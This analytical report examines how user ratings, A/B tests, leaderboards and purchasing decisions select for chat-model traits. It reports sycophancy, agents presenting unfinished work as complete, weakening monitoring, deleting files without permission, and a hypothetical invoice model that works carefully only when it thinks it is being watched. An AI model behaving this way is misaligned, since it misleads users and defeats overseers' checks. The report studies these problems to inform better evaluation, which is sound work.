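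The A/B test was a weak check on this reward because it measured some of the same reactions. OpenAI's tests count thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If flattery gets thumbs-ups, a model trained to get them will flatter more and then score well in a test that counts them. Similarly, Meta's aggressive version would have won a test decided by hearts, even though it said goodbye unnecessarily.

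A measure not used in training can help, as engagement did with Meta's version 12. But in the trial, HH also did better on daily return visits, which OpenAI doesn't list among its rewards, so adding a measure of continued use would not have stopped the launch. A direct test for sycophancy might have stopped it, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The favorable trial and the complaints may be consistent. An A/B test measures an average, which can improve even if a minority strongly dislikes the change. The *Times* investigation describes the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users, so they may not have been typical. People may also notice flattery in a screenshot of someone else's conversation that they would have enjoyed in their own.

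### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It would also explain even small updates and their known limitations when announcing them.

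Most of these promises concern the decision to release a model. For training, OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily. This is sensible but hard to do. Han and colleagues found that long-term outcomes, such as whether a user stays, can be much harder to predict than immediate reactions. If a tenant stops using a chatbot in June, the developer can't easily tell which answer in May was responsible.

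Restoring the earlier version didn't fully solve the problem either. OpenAI returned to a late-March update known internally as GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it.

The *Times* journalists identified almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while they were talking with ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine others went to the hospital. It isn't possible to tell from these cases how often such crises would have happened with a less agreeable model. They are also too rare, among hundreds of millions of users, to affect an average rating.

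In August 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional beliefs more. Some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company spokesperson defended the attention to return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

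People can also return because they have become attached to a model. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day. That could be about 100,000 people, according to Fortune (2026). Some protested, partly because they found the newer model's personality colder. Their loyalty is evidence that they valued GPT-4o, but we can't tell from daily use alone whether it gave them good advice.

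### How users rated risky conversations with Claude

Sycophancy is one of several ways a well-liked answer can leave a user worse off. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions.

For example, a tenant may suspect that their landlord is spying on them, and Claude may confirm it without evidence, which could distort the tenant's beliefs. If the tenant asks who is in the right and adopts Claude's verdict on the landlord's character, that verdict may replace the tenant's own judgment. And if Claude writes an angry message that the tenant sends unchanged, the tenant may have done something that doesn't fit their values.

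The researchers usually couldn't see what happened to users afterward, so they measured the potential for distortion rather than the harm itself. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential was rare in 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. Anthropic puts it at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

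To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types of distortion, thumbs-ups made up a larger share of ratings in conversations with moderate or severe potential than in the sample as a whole.

The paper shows the rates in a chart, but its text gives only the direction of the difference. The same pattern appeared in every subject area the researchers checked, so it is not just a result of people being happier with personal conversations than with help on code.

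### When users had acted on the advice

The share of thumbs-ups was well below average when a conversation contained signs that a distortion had taken effect, meaning that the user appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgment that wasn't really theirs. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it.

Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of those beliefs, but most continued to believe them. Like voters on Chatbot Arena, they couldn't mark down a response for an error they hadn't noticed.

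The drop in ratings doesn't show that people who follow such advice are usually disappointed. Sharma and colleagues identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, and a user who writes "I should have listened to my intuition" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The method also misses people who regretted an action but never returned to tell Claude, and those who were satisfied with the result.

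The result for value judgments may also be based on few conversations. In the larger sample of 1.5 million, the researchers found no clear case of a user adopting a judgment that wasn't their own.

### Who presses the button

Anthropic notes that people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and that the sample probably overrepresents especially helpful and especially bad conversations. Pressing the button also shares the full conversation with Anthropic, which could discourage some people from rating private conversations.

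Each rating applied to the whole conversation. A user could have liked Claude's help with a budget and ignored its opinion of their partner, but the thumbs-up would count for both. Users also didn't see a more careful answer for comparison. The high ratings show that people generally didn't rate risky conversations poorly, but some users might have preferred a reply that questioned their suspicions.

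The classification adds some uncertainty. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of the human's, but the scale has only four levels. This measure counts a mild rating and a moderate rating as agreeing, even though the analysis of thumbs-ups divided conversations between those two levels.

Changes in who gives ratings can also look like changes in the model. Over the year, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential increased. Claude may have become riskier, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or better models may have made fewer coding mistakes and drawn fewer complaints about them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues found increases within the riskiest subjects too, so a change in topics can't be the whole explanation.

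Training directly on these ratings could encourage the risky answers. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models also favored such answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit distorted answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then had the reward model pick the best answer from larger and larger groups.

The share of distorting answers changed little. This reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not strongly prefer the risky ones, though the thumbs-ups might have suggested it would. It didn't reliably reject them either. The researchers recommend building reward models that explicitly account for users' ability to judge and decide for themselves.

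## What buyers can select for

Developers train and choose models partly by what users like. Buyers then select among those models by deciding which to pay for, and a model that sells well helps fund its successors. But buyers can only favor traits they can see, test or hear about. Consumers, programmers and large companies learn about models in different ways.

### Consumers

The most detailed evidence of what consumers want comes from Chatbot Arena votes. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used about 85,000 head-to-head comparisons to estimate how much voters value each model trait and how widely their tastes differ. Nearly all voters valued benchmark performance. By these estimates, a model that scores ten points higher on a 100-point index of benchmark results would win about 58% of decisive votes against an otherwise identical rival.

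Tastes in style varied much more. Caoui assumed that each taste follows a bell curve across voters, and the fitted curves imply that about a quarter of voters prefer shorter answers and nearly half would rather not see emojis. An average over all voters is therefore a better guide to a model's capability than to whether a particular person will enjoy its style. Someone who cares about style can learn more from ten minutes with the free version than from that average.

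Real purchases depend on price, habit and links to other products like Gmail, which a battle leaves out. Price matters less to consumers than one might expect, because only about 5% of ChatGPT's users had a paid subscription, according to a *Financial Times* figure that Caoui cites. Style can outweigh capability for some users. After launching the more capable GPT-5, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o because many people preferred its manner.

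There is little evidence on how many consumers consult rankings. Hundreds of millions of people used chat models every week by mid-2025, while Arena reported about ten million monthly users a year later, so most consumers have probably never voted there. They may still see Arena's ranking in advertising or the news. Caoui notes that Google and xAI have cited it in launch announcements, as Meta did for Llama 4.

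People also bet on the ranking each month through the prediction market Polymarket, which uses Arena's text leaderboard to settle which company has "the best AI model". The monthly volumes for August 2025 to October 2026 in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) total about $202 million. The December contracts use the ranking without style control, so a model can win partly because of the length and formatting of its answers.

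These bets show that people now use the ranking as shorthand for "best". They don't show that buyers follow it, because traders only need to predict which model will rank first, whether or not they would use it. The money at stake may also give someone a reason to rig votes.

### Programmers who build apps

Programmers who build apps on a chat model usually pay by the token, and many can switch models easily. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of models, a customer switches by changing one line of code.

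*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A typical leading version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival companies took four-fifths of the lost share.

Zhang and colleagues found that a model version one standard deviation more capable than an otherwise similar one had about fifteen times the market share. They measured capability with benchmarks, so their results don't show whether customers had read a leaderboard, tried the models or followed a coworker's advice. The study excludes the developers' own chat products and large companies with negotiated contracts.

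The speed of switching depended on the task. A leading version's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, and it didn't decline at all in translation. Programmers may notice a weaker model sooner because its code fails to run. Extra capability may also be worth less in role-play and translation. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that customers mostly chose considerably less capable models for those tasks.

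Demirer and colleagues also found that open models handled less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter, even though they cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Customers who chose closed models must have been paying for something other than benchmark scores, perhaps reliability, a familiar brand or a quality that the benchmarks missed.

Few firms seem to compare models continuously. In any month, at least half the firms in the study used only one model, and most of the others sent more than 90% of their work to a single model.

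Personal advice may matter more than rankings. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and seven relied heavily on their own trials. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes to fixed benchmarks, partly because they found the rankings easier to interpret.

The researchers describe a paradox in which all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but kept using them as rough aids. That seems inconsistent with their finding that five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. Only three described using rankings to narrow their options. Eight people from one university's network can't represent programmers in general, but they show that technical skill doesn't guarantee familiarity with the rankings. Participants may also have learned of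 leaderboard results through their peers.

### Companies and public bodies

Large organizations seem to use rankings mainly to shortlist models. In Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, chief information officers described external evaluations such as Chatbot Arena as a first filter, after which they ran their own tests and asked employees for feedback. Employees' satisfaction also influenced purchases directly. Many of the executives had bought the business version of ChatGPT after staff came to love the consumer one.

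This survey warrants some caution because it comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Arena and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, in OpenAI. The survey's text gives no figure for how many companies use Chatbot Arena as a filter.

In the firm's next survey, 81% of chief information officers used at least three model families in testing or production, up from 68% a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. This doesn't necessarily contradict Demirer and colleagues, who measured how much work each model did. The survey covered very large companies and included models they were only testing.

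Independent evidence from the City of Amsterdam suggests that scores can distort a decision even when people don't understand them. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports interviews with 18 city employees, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. They struggled to connect a benchmark score with their own projects, but said raw scores would still make them more likely to choose the top model over one that might work equally well and fit the city's values better. They were predicting their choices, not reporting actual purchases, and were discussing fixed benchmarks rather than votes.

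The top scorer can also be worse than its score suggests. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 fixed benchmarks and found that luck had probably raised the winner's score by more than one percentage point on seven of them. On 12, the evidence could not distinguish the winner from at least one other model.

### What buyers can see, learn or never know

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished between qualities that buyers can inspect before a purchase and those they learn about only through use. A shopper can see the color of a coat in the store but has to wear it to find out whether it keeps out the rain. Three years later, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added qualities that a buyer can't judge even after use. Their best-known examples involve repairs and surgery. A patient who recovers after an appendix operation may never know whether it was necessary.

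A letter to a landlord can have all three kinds. The tenant can see its tone before sending it, and learns later whether the deposit comes back. If the landlord pays, the tenant may never find out that the letter cited the wrong law, because nobody had a reason to check.

Which traits a buyer can inspect can depend on the buyer's expertise and money. A lawyer can check a citation before sending a letter. A programmer may see a security hole in a piece of code, while a shop owner would discover it only after an attack, if at all.

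The table applies this distinction to the two crowd signals.

| Trait | When an ordinary buyer can judge it | What battles show | What thumbs-ups and continued use show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Before buying, in a short trial | The crowd's average taste | Users' enjoyment, with extra weight on warm or cheerful moments |
| Task success | In use, if the result is visible | Success on short tasks that voters can judge on the spot | Some longer-term success, mixed with habit, price and convenience |
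| Factual accuracy | In use if someone checks, otherwise often never | Large differences, but not errors that voters miss | Errors that users discover and blame on the model |
| Flattery | Often never, for the person being flattered | A mixture of deserved and undeserved agreement | Satisfaction, which flattery can raise |
| Rare severe faults | After an incident, if the buyer recognizes the cause | Almost nothing, because few voters meet them | Individual complaints, but hardly any change in averages |
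| Conduct when unobserved | Often never | Nothing direct | Nothing direct, unless visible damage follows |

Buyers can use crowd signals to select for a popular style and for success on short, visible tasks. They can also select for accuracy, but to a lesser extent, because voters notice only some errors. For other traits, a high rank or rating gives buyers little reason to prefer one model to another.

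### How sales could favor seeming well-behaved

Suppose two developers sell models that process invoices. Model A checks every invoice against the original order. Model B does so only when a person is likely to review the result, and otherwise approves anything that looks plausible. A buyer's staff review a few invoices during a trial and find both models equally careful.

Sales could then favor model B, by the following argument:

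1. Buyers can't tell the two models apart with the information they use.
2. Real good conduct costs a developer more than the appearance of it.
3. The developer that saves this cost can charge less or improve something that buyers can see.
4. Buyers respond to the lower price or the visible improvement, so model B sells more.
5. Developers keep what sold well when they build their next models.

If all five hold, the market gradually fills with models like B, even if every buyer would have paid more for A. George Akerlof made a related argument about used cars in 1970. Buyers who can't recognize a good car will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling them.

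Nobody has to intend deception. Model B's developer may have trained it on work that people reviewed, and may sincerely believe that the model is always careful. The developer saved money by not investigating further.

Estimates by Zhang and colleagues give a rough idea of how strongly buyers might respond. If the two models were otherwise equal and B cost 10% less, B would get about 52% of their combined sales. If B's developer instead used the savings to raise its capability by a tenth of a standard deviation, B would get about 57%. These figures come from comparisons between versions that differed in many ways, so they illustrate the argument rather than predict real sales. Still, they suggest a developer would gain more by moving effort from hidden conduct to visible capability than by cutting the price.

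### How well the premises hold

Crowd leaderboards and user ratings make some very different models look alike. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, for example, guess at very different rates. Buyers can see that difference by looking up a test of guessing, so only those who stop at the leaderboard will miss it. Differences in how models behave when unobserved are much harder for buyers to detect, because an ordinary trial is also a form of observation.

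There is little direct evidence of what it costs to make a model behave well. Zhang and colleagues point out that no developer discloses how much of its spending goes into a single version. Outsiders have even more trouble finding out how much went into making that version honest or careful.

One drawback of holding back a finished model for more testing is that its lead over rivals shrinks in the meantime. At the rate rivals took market share on OpenRouter, a four-week delay could reduce a leading version's starting share by about a fifth, assuming its rivals don't wait too.

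Another drawback is that voters dislike tentative answers. Caoui found this on every topic. A tentative answer would win about 45% of decisive votes against an otherwise equal neutral one, and a model would need about six more points on the benchmark index to make up the difference. Some of these answers probably hedged needlessly and deserved to lose, but a developer may also lose votes for teaching its model to admit real doubt.

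For flattery, the pressure may be weaker than the argument assumes, since users in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment didn't prefer the more flattering chatbot.

The premise that buyers respond is stronger for capability than for price. If price decided most sales, the open models that cost 90% less should have had far more than 30% of the tokens. Buyers may have seen differences between the models that the benchmarks missed. Price may matter more for simple tasks. One executive in Wang and colleagues' survey said that all the models now performed well enough for most tasks, so pricing had become much more important. Consumers who use free versions can't respond to a lower price, but they can respond to a more capable or more pleasant model.

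It is also unclear how much buyers reward good conduct they can see. Caoui's estimates cover benchmark scores, tone and formatting, and Zhang and colleagues' estimates cover capability, price and speed. Neither set covers honesty or safety.

There is good evidence that developers keep what users like. Meta and OpenAI used trials with real users to decide which versions to release. Revenue is a less precise guide, because a company can't easily tell which of a model's many traits led to a sale.

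A weaker form of the argument needs only the first premise. If real and apparent good conduct cost developers the same, neither would sell better. Model A would then have no disadvantage, but buyers would still give its developer no reason to keep it careful.

### What repeated use reveals

Buyers who use a model every day learn things that a trial doesn't show. Daily use is most informative about task success and common faults, such as ignoring instructions or making the same mistake in every spreadsheet. If the model keeps failing, customers can leave, and how quickly OpenRouter's programming customers switch models suggests that many would.

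Experience helps much less with rare faults. Someone who has five conversations a day for twelve weeks has about a one-in-three chance of encountering a fault that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. For a fault in 1 of every 10,000, the chance is about 4%. By then the developer may have released a new version, and what the user learned about the old one may no longer apply.

A company with thousands of conversations a day will encounter rare faults much sooner, but someone still has to recognize them. If model B approves a false invoice and nobody audits the accounts, the buyer won't learn of the fault from another year of use, and may even grow more confident in the model. Repeated use also does little to expose flattery that the user believes.

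Switching models can also be difficult. Executives in Wang and colleagues' survey said it had become harder as they built longer, multistep tasks around a particular model. One had pages of instructions written specifically for OpenAI's models. A company in that position may put up with a fault it would have rejected during a trial.

### What large buyers can test

A company can test models on its own work before it buys. Salesforce, which sells customer management software, built an internal benchmark for that purpose, according to Fortune (2025). Such tests measure task success and factual accuracy on the buyer's material. They can also measure flattery if they include cases where a customer is confidently wrong.

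*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends testing a model with the settings the buyer will use and checking its reports of success against independent evidence. For the invoice models, the buyer would compare the approvals with the original orders instead of accepting a message that everything matched. This catches a model that reports doing work it skipped, as long as the test includes the conditions under which the model skips work.

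Testing for rare faults is expensive. To be 95% confident that a fault occurs less than once in 1,000 tasks, a company needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. For a rate below once in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. A person or program also has to judge every result correctly, and *Beyond Leaderboards* warns that paying an AI model to judge them can be a substantial expense.

More tests of the same kind may not show how a model behaves when unobserved. If model B can recognize a test, it could pass all 30,000 and still approve false invoices at night. A surprise audit of real work would be better evidence because the model would have less chance to prepare.

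Small buyers may benefit when large ones demand improvements, as long as the developer sells the same model to both. But a bank's tests on loan documents are little help to a tenants' advice center that needs to know how well the model handles deposit law.

### When embarrassment is costly

Public criticism can penalize developers for faults that hardly affect a model's average rating. One documented case may be enough for a news story, even if the fault occurs only once in a million conversations. Developers respond to this pressure, as Meta did after the complaints that followed Llama 4's launch and as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update.

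This reply applies best to rare, severe faults and to flattery or factual errors that are obvious in a screenshot. Someone has to discover the fault, connect it to the model and persuade others that it matters. An invented court case is easier to show to a journalist than a thousand slightly careless invoice checks spread across many companies.

A developer that considers only money will take more care if the chance of exposure multiplied by the resulting loss is greater than what it saves by being careless. If carelessness saves it $10 million and the chance of exposure is 5%, the loss would have to exceed $200 million. If the chance is 0.1%, the loss would have to exceed $10 billion. Embarrassment is therefore a weak deterrent to conduct that almost nobody can observe, however angry the public would be if it knew.

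Fear of embarrassment can also lead a developer to hide a fault instead of fixing it. After a scandal, the quickest response may be to train the model not to repeat the behavior in the situations reporters tested.

### Whether good conduct comes with capability

Developers may not have to choose between capability and good conduct. A model that understands a request better should make fewer mistakes and need fewer corrections. Training a model to check every invoice may also be simpler than training it to behave one way on work that gets reviewed and another way on the rest. In that case, model A could be cheaper, and buyers who paid only for capability would also get good conduct.

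This seems most plausible for task success and for factual errors caused by a lack of knowledge. It is less convincing for admitting ignorance, since Claude Fable 5.1, which gave the most correct answers on Artificial Analysis's test, also guessed often. Claude Opus 4.6's low rate of flattery may reflect its developer's choices more than its capability.

Even the traits that buyers can see don't always improve together. In Caoui's estimates, a higher coding score made voters less likely to choose a model's answer on at least half of the writing, casual conversation and information-seeking prompts. Caoui suggests that improving models' coding may have made them less fluent.

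Greater capability could improve or worsen how a model behaves when unobserved. A more capable model can check invoices with less effort, but it may also be better at recognizing when somebody is watching. The selection argument depends on whether taking real care becomes easier more quickly than appearing to take care. Benchmark scores and votes would rise in either case, so buyers couldn't use them to tell which had happened.

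## Measures that could tell buyers more

Buyers would learn more from votes if better-informed people cast them, or if people voted after seeing how the model's advice turned out. Both changes make each vote harder to collect, so a leaderboard that adopts them gets fewer votes.

### Who votes

Expert panels catch more errors than ordinary voters, but they take longer. A good chance of detecting a 10-point gap between two models requires 9,500 decisive votes. At four minutes a battle, about the pace of Chiang and colleagues' experts, those votes would take about 630 hours, or $63,000 if experts charge $100 an hour. Expert panels therefore improve coverage but reduce resolution. They are also easier to game than a crowd in one respect, because a developer can hire similar experts and train a model on their preferences.

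A cheaper substitute is to sort the prompts instead of the voters. Arena (2026) compares models on expert-level prompts in a category called Arena Expert. A difficult prompt suggests that the voter knows the subject, but the voter may still not check the answer.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest using representative pools of raters to reduce the reward for unwarranted agreement. Keeping out fake accounts is not enough to make a pool representative. On SEAL Showdown, Scale AI admits only verified users and allows each person one account, yet 89% of its users had a college degree, only 5% had no education beyond high school, and their median age was 31.

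Scale AI could give more weight to that 5%, as pollsters do, but the scores would become less precise. If the group made up 35% of the population Scale AI wanted to represent, each of the group's votes would have to count about ten times as much as anyone else's. The margins of error would then be as wide as if the leaderboard had only about a third of its votes.

Scale AI also makes its ranking harder to train for by withholding from outsiders the votes behind it and similar data from the previous 60 days. This protects against developers learning the crowd's latest habits, but they can still study tastes that last longer than two months.

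### What voters have to answer

Changing the question that raters are asked takes almost no effort and can change which answers win. The Community Alignment project told raters to go by their own values, and they showed almost no preference for agreeable answers, though other differences between this project and others may explain that. A leaderboard could also ask voters which answer they would rely on if money were at stake.

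But asking voters a new question doesn't give them knowledge they lack. A tenant asked to rate a letter's accuracy will probably rate how accurate it sounds, and developers can also train models to sound accurate.

Leaderboards could also publish how often voters reject both models on each topic. Chatbot Arena and SEAL Showdown already let voters do this, but their ranking formulas treat it as a tie. The rejection rates would reveal subjects on which every model does badly, which no ranking can show.

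In July 2026, Arena (2026) introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking. The software samples battles, extracts claims that a web search can settle, and estimates the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. By default, these comparisons count for 25% of the score and votes for 75%.

Arena has checked more than 2 million claims this way, from about 170,000 battles. In ordinary text battles, 87% of the claims were true. Models were least accurate on legal and government questions.

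Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on facts increased. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply, Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, and OpenAI's models mostly rose. Voter preference and factual accuracy were only weakly correlated, so fact-checking tells buyers something that more votes would not. OpenAI's good result is compatible with GPT-6.2 Astra's frequent guessing on a test of hard questions, because that model came out later and the test measures something different from the accuracy of claims in everyday chats.

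The averaging can be gamed. An answer with four true claims and one invented court case is 80% true. If the model adds fifteen trivial truths, the figure rises to 95% even though the invented case remains. A model that makes no checkable claims can't lose a factual comparison, though it would probably lose votes.

### Ratings after the consequences

Three months after a tenant sends a landlord a model-written letter asking for money, a leaderboard's operators could ask whether the landlord paid, so that the rating could reflect the result. Battles don't suit this method because the user reads letters from two models but sends only one. The operators would have to give each user one model at random and then compare the outcomes.

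Suppose 60% of tenants recover their deposits with one model's letters and 65% with another's. A follow-up survey would need about 1,470 replies per model to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If one user in ten replies, each model has to write nearly 15,000 letters.

The bigger drawback is the delay, because a typical leading model on OpenRouter has already lost half its share of revenue three months after launch. Delayed ratings may therefore be more useful as a record of how a developer's models tend to turn out than as a guide to its current model.

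Records of whether tenants recovered their deposits would also be harder to fake than a good first impression, because a model can sound confident without helping a tenant recover a deposit. But a developer could improve its model's record by having it turn away tenants with weak cases.

### Arena's agent leaderboard

Agents give quicker evidence of results, because the computer they work on records what happened. In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for models that carry out whole jobs, such as repairing a program or analyzing a company's accounts. It assigns models to work sessions at random and ranks them by five signals instead of pairwise votes.

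| Signal | What Arena records | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove" | User |
| Praise or complaint | Whether the user's praise outnumbered their complaints | User |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the model's fix after correcting it | User |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the model needed after one failed (Bash is a program that runs typed commands) | Computer |
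| Tool hallucination | Whether the model called a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

The tool hallucination signal doesn't count made-up facts, so a model could invent a court case in every report and still score perfectly on it.

For each signal, Arena calculates:

effect = average result with this model − average result with a model picked at random

The calculation corrects for some models appearing more often than others and gives recent sessions more weight. Arena then averages the five effects into a score called net improvement. For example, a model with effects of +10, +8, +6, +4 and +2 percentage points would score +6%. Arena updated the signals on 18 November 2026 and introduced a new Agent Arena Index, so later scores may not be comparable with those from the summer.

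The order of models on the agent leaderboard differs considerably from the text ranking. The table compares the agent leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 13 August with the text ranking for 31 August to 6 September, as IT之家 reported it.

| Model | Place among agents | Net improvement | Median cost per task | Place on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | 1 | +12.19% | $1.78 | 9 |
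| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | +12.01% | $2.18 | 1 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 4 | +10.86% | $1.38 | below 10 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 11 | +7.61% | $0.38 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | +6.89% | $0.84 | 6 |

OpenAI had at least three of the top ten agents but none of the top ten chat models. The rankings are less than four weeks apart, so newly released models can't explain much of the difference. But Claude Fable 5 did well in both, and the gap between the top two agents is too small to matter to most buyers.

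The costs may be more useful than the ranks. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 5 cost $3.31 per task and scored slightly lower than at the cheaper setting in the table. Arena also found that some models with low list prices were expensive in practice because they took more steps or needed more attempts to satisfy the user.

The August leaderboard used 1.8 million sessions with 49 models, or about 37,000 per model. If every session had a clear outcome, a success rate based on 37,000 sessions would have a margin of error of half a percentage point. The true margins must be wider, because many users never click anything.

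### Work that only looks finished

Three of the five signals still depend on whether the user is satisfied. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the agent's claim will click "approve". A developer could raise a model's score by training it to describe its work confidently or to avoid commands that might fail.

Other researchers have found the same problem. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers worked with agents for two weeks, and in several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed it had not. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts of real programming work. In the public transcripts, agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions and weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%.

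AI agents can complete a task correctly and still break safety rules. ShellBench, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, recorded 2,589 safety failures among 26,151 runs with correct results, according to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026). That is about one failure for every ten correct runs, and a measure of task success would miss all of them.

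In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which counts unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). The index covers 27 models and 90,000 real sessions. In some of the sessions, agents deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they never made. IT之家 reported that several OpenAI models ranked near the top and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked sixth. On the text leaderboard a month later, Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth and OpenAI's best model was 23rd.

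The index averages about 3,300 sessions per model, enough to measure the rate of a fault that occurs in 2% of sessions to within half a percentage point. But a fault that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 sessions would show up only about three times.

Real sessions involve the tasks people bring to models, and they give the model fewer signs that it is being tested than a laboratory test does. But a person or program has to read users' work, which reduces their privacy. If an AI model does the reading, it may also be biased. Arena found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

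Dangerous requests are so rare in ordinary use that testers have to stage them. 凤凰网科技's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026) describes a preview of an agent safety ranking that Arena published on 3 December. From 180,000 real conversations, Arena picked 735 requests that a model should refuse. It gave each one to 15 open-weight models five times, on computers with no internet connection. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, and 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Arena has not yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini this way.

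Trying each request five times revealed more than a single attempt would have. M3.1 Flash complied at least once with 68% of the requests. If its compliance were random, the figure would be about 95%, so it must refuse some requests quite reliably. In 29.5% of cases, a model took an action before refusing, so a voter who read only the final message would have thought the model behaved well.

### Information that users cannot supply

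Developers know things about their models that no user can observe, such as which tests a model failed before release. They publish some of this in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities, risks and test results. A system card can cover faults that are too rare or too well hidden for users to notice. But the developer chooses the tests and writes the card, so it can leave out an embarrassing result or train the model on tests similar to the ones it reports.

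Results are easier to compare when one tester examines many models. Anthropic (2026) has run the same tests of agent misconduct on models from six developers, including its own. However, Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its rivals.

Government institutes are more independent. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) ran three agents through the same 12 realistic tasks, using separately built test systems, to see whether the agents leaked data. None was fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. In another government evaluation, British testers found that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorized actions online (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

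Such testing often depends on the developer's cooperation. For example, the UK AI Security Institute needed access from Anthropic to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* also cautions that these tests are "still nascent", because the tester has to find out whether a model will misbehave, not just whether it can.

### What the law requires

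Three American states have passed laws requiring large developers to disclose some safety information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

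Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws will help the public more than they help a buyer choose between two models. California's law is mainly about catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm from an agent that approves false invoices falls far below that threshold. Incident reports go to the state, which publishes only anonymized summaries, so a buyer can't look up a particular model's record.

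An audit can show whether a developer followed its own framework. If the framework doesn't cover flattery or careless work, the buyer learns nothing about them from a clean audit. Developers could also write vague frameworks that are easy to follow, and auditors who depend on developers for fees may be reluctant to object.

Buyers also have trouble comparing what developers publish. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of public information about 30 agents, looked for 45 items on each and found many missing. Only one of the five agents from Chinese companies had a documented safety framework, though the others may have had unpublished ones. System cards can run to more than a hundred pages, and two developers rarely report the same test under the same conditions. Unlike a bank, a tenants' advice center probably can't pay someone to work through these documents, so it needs a summary.

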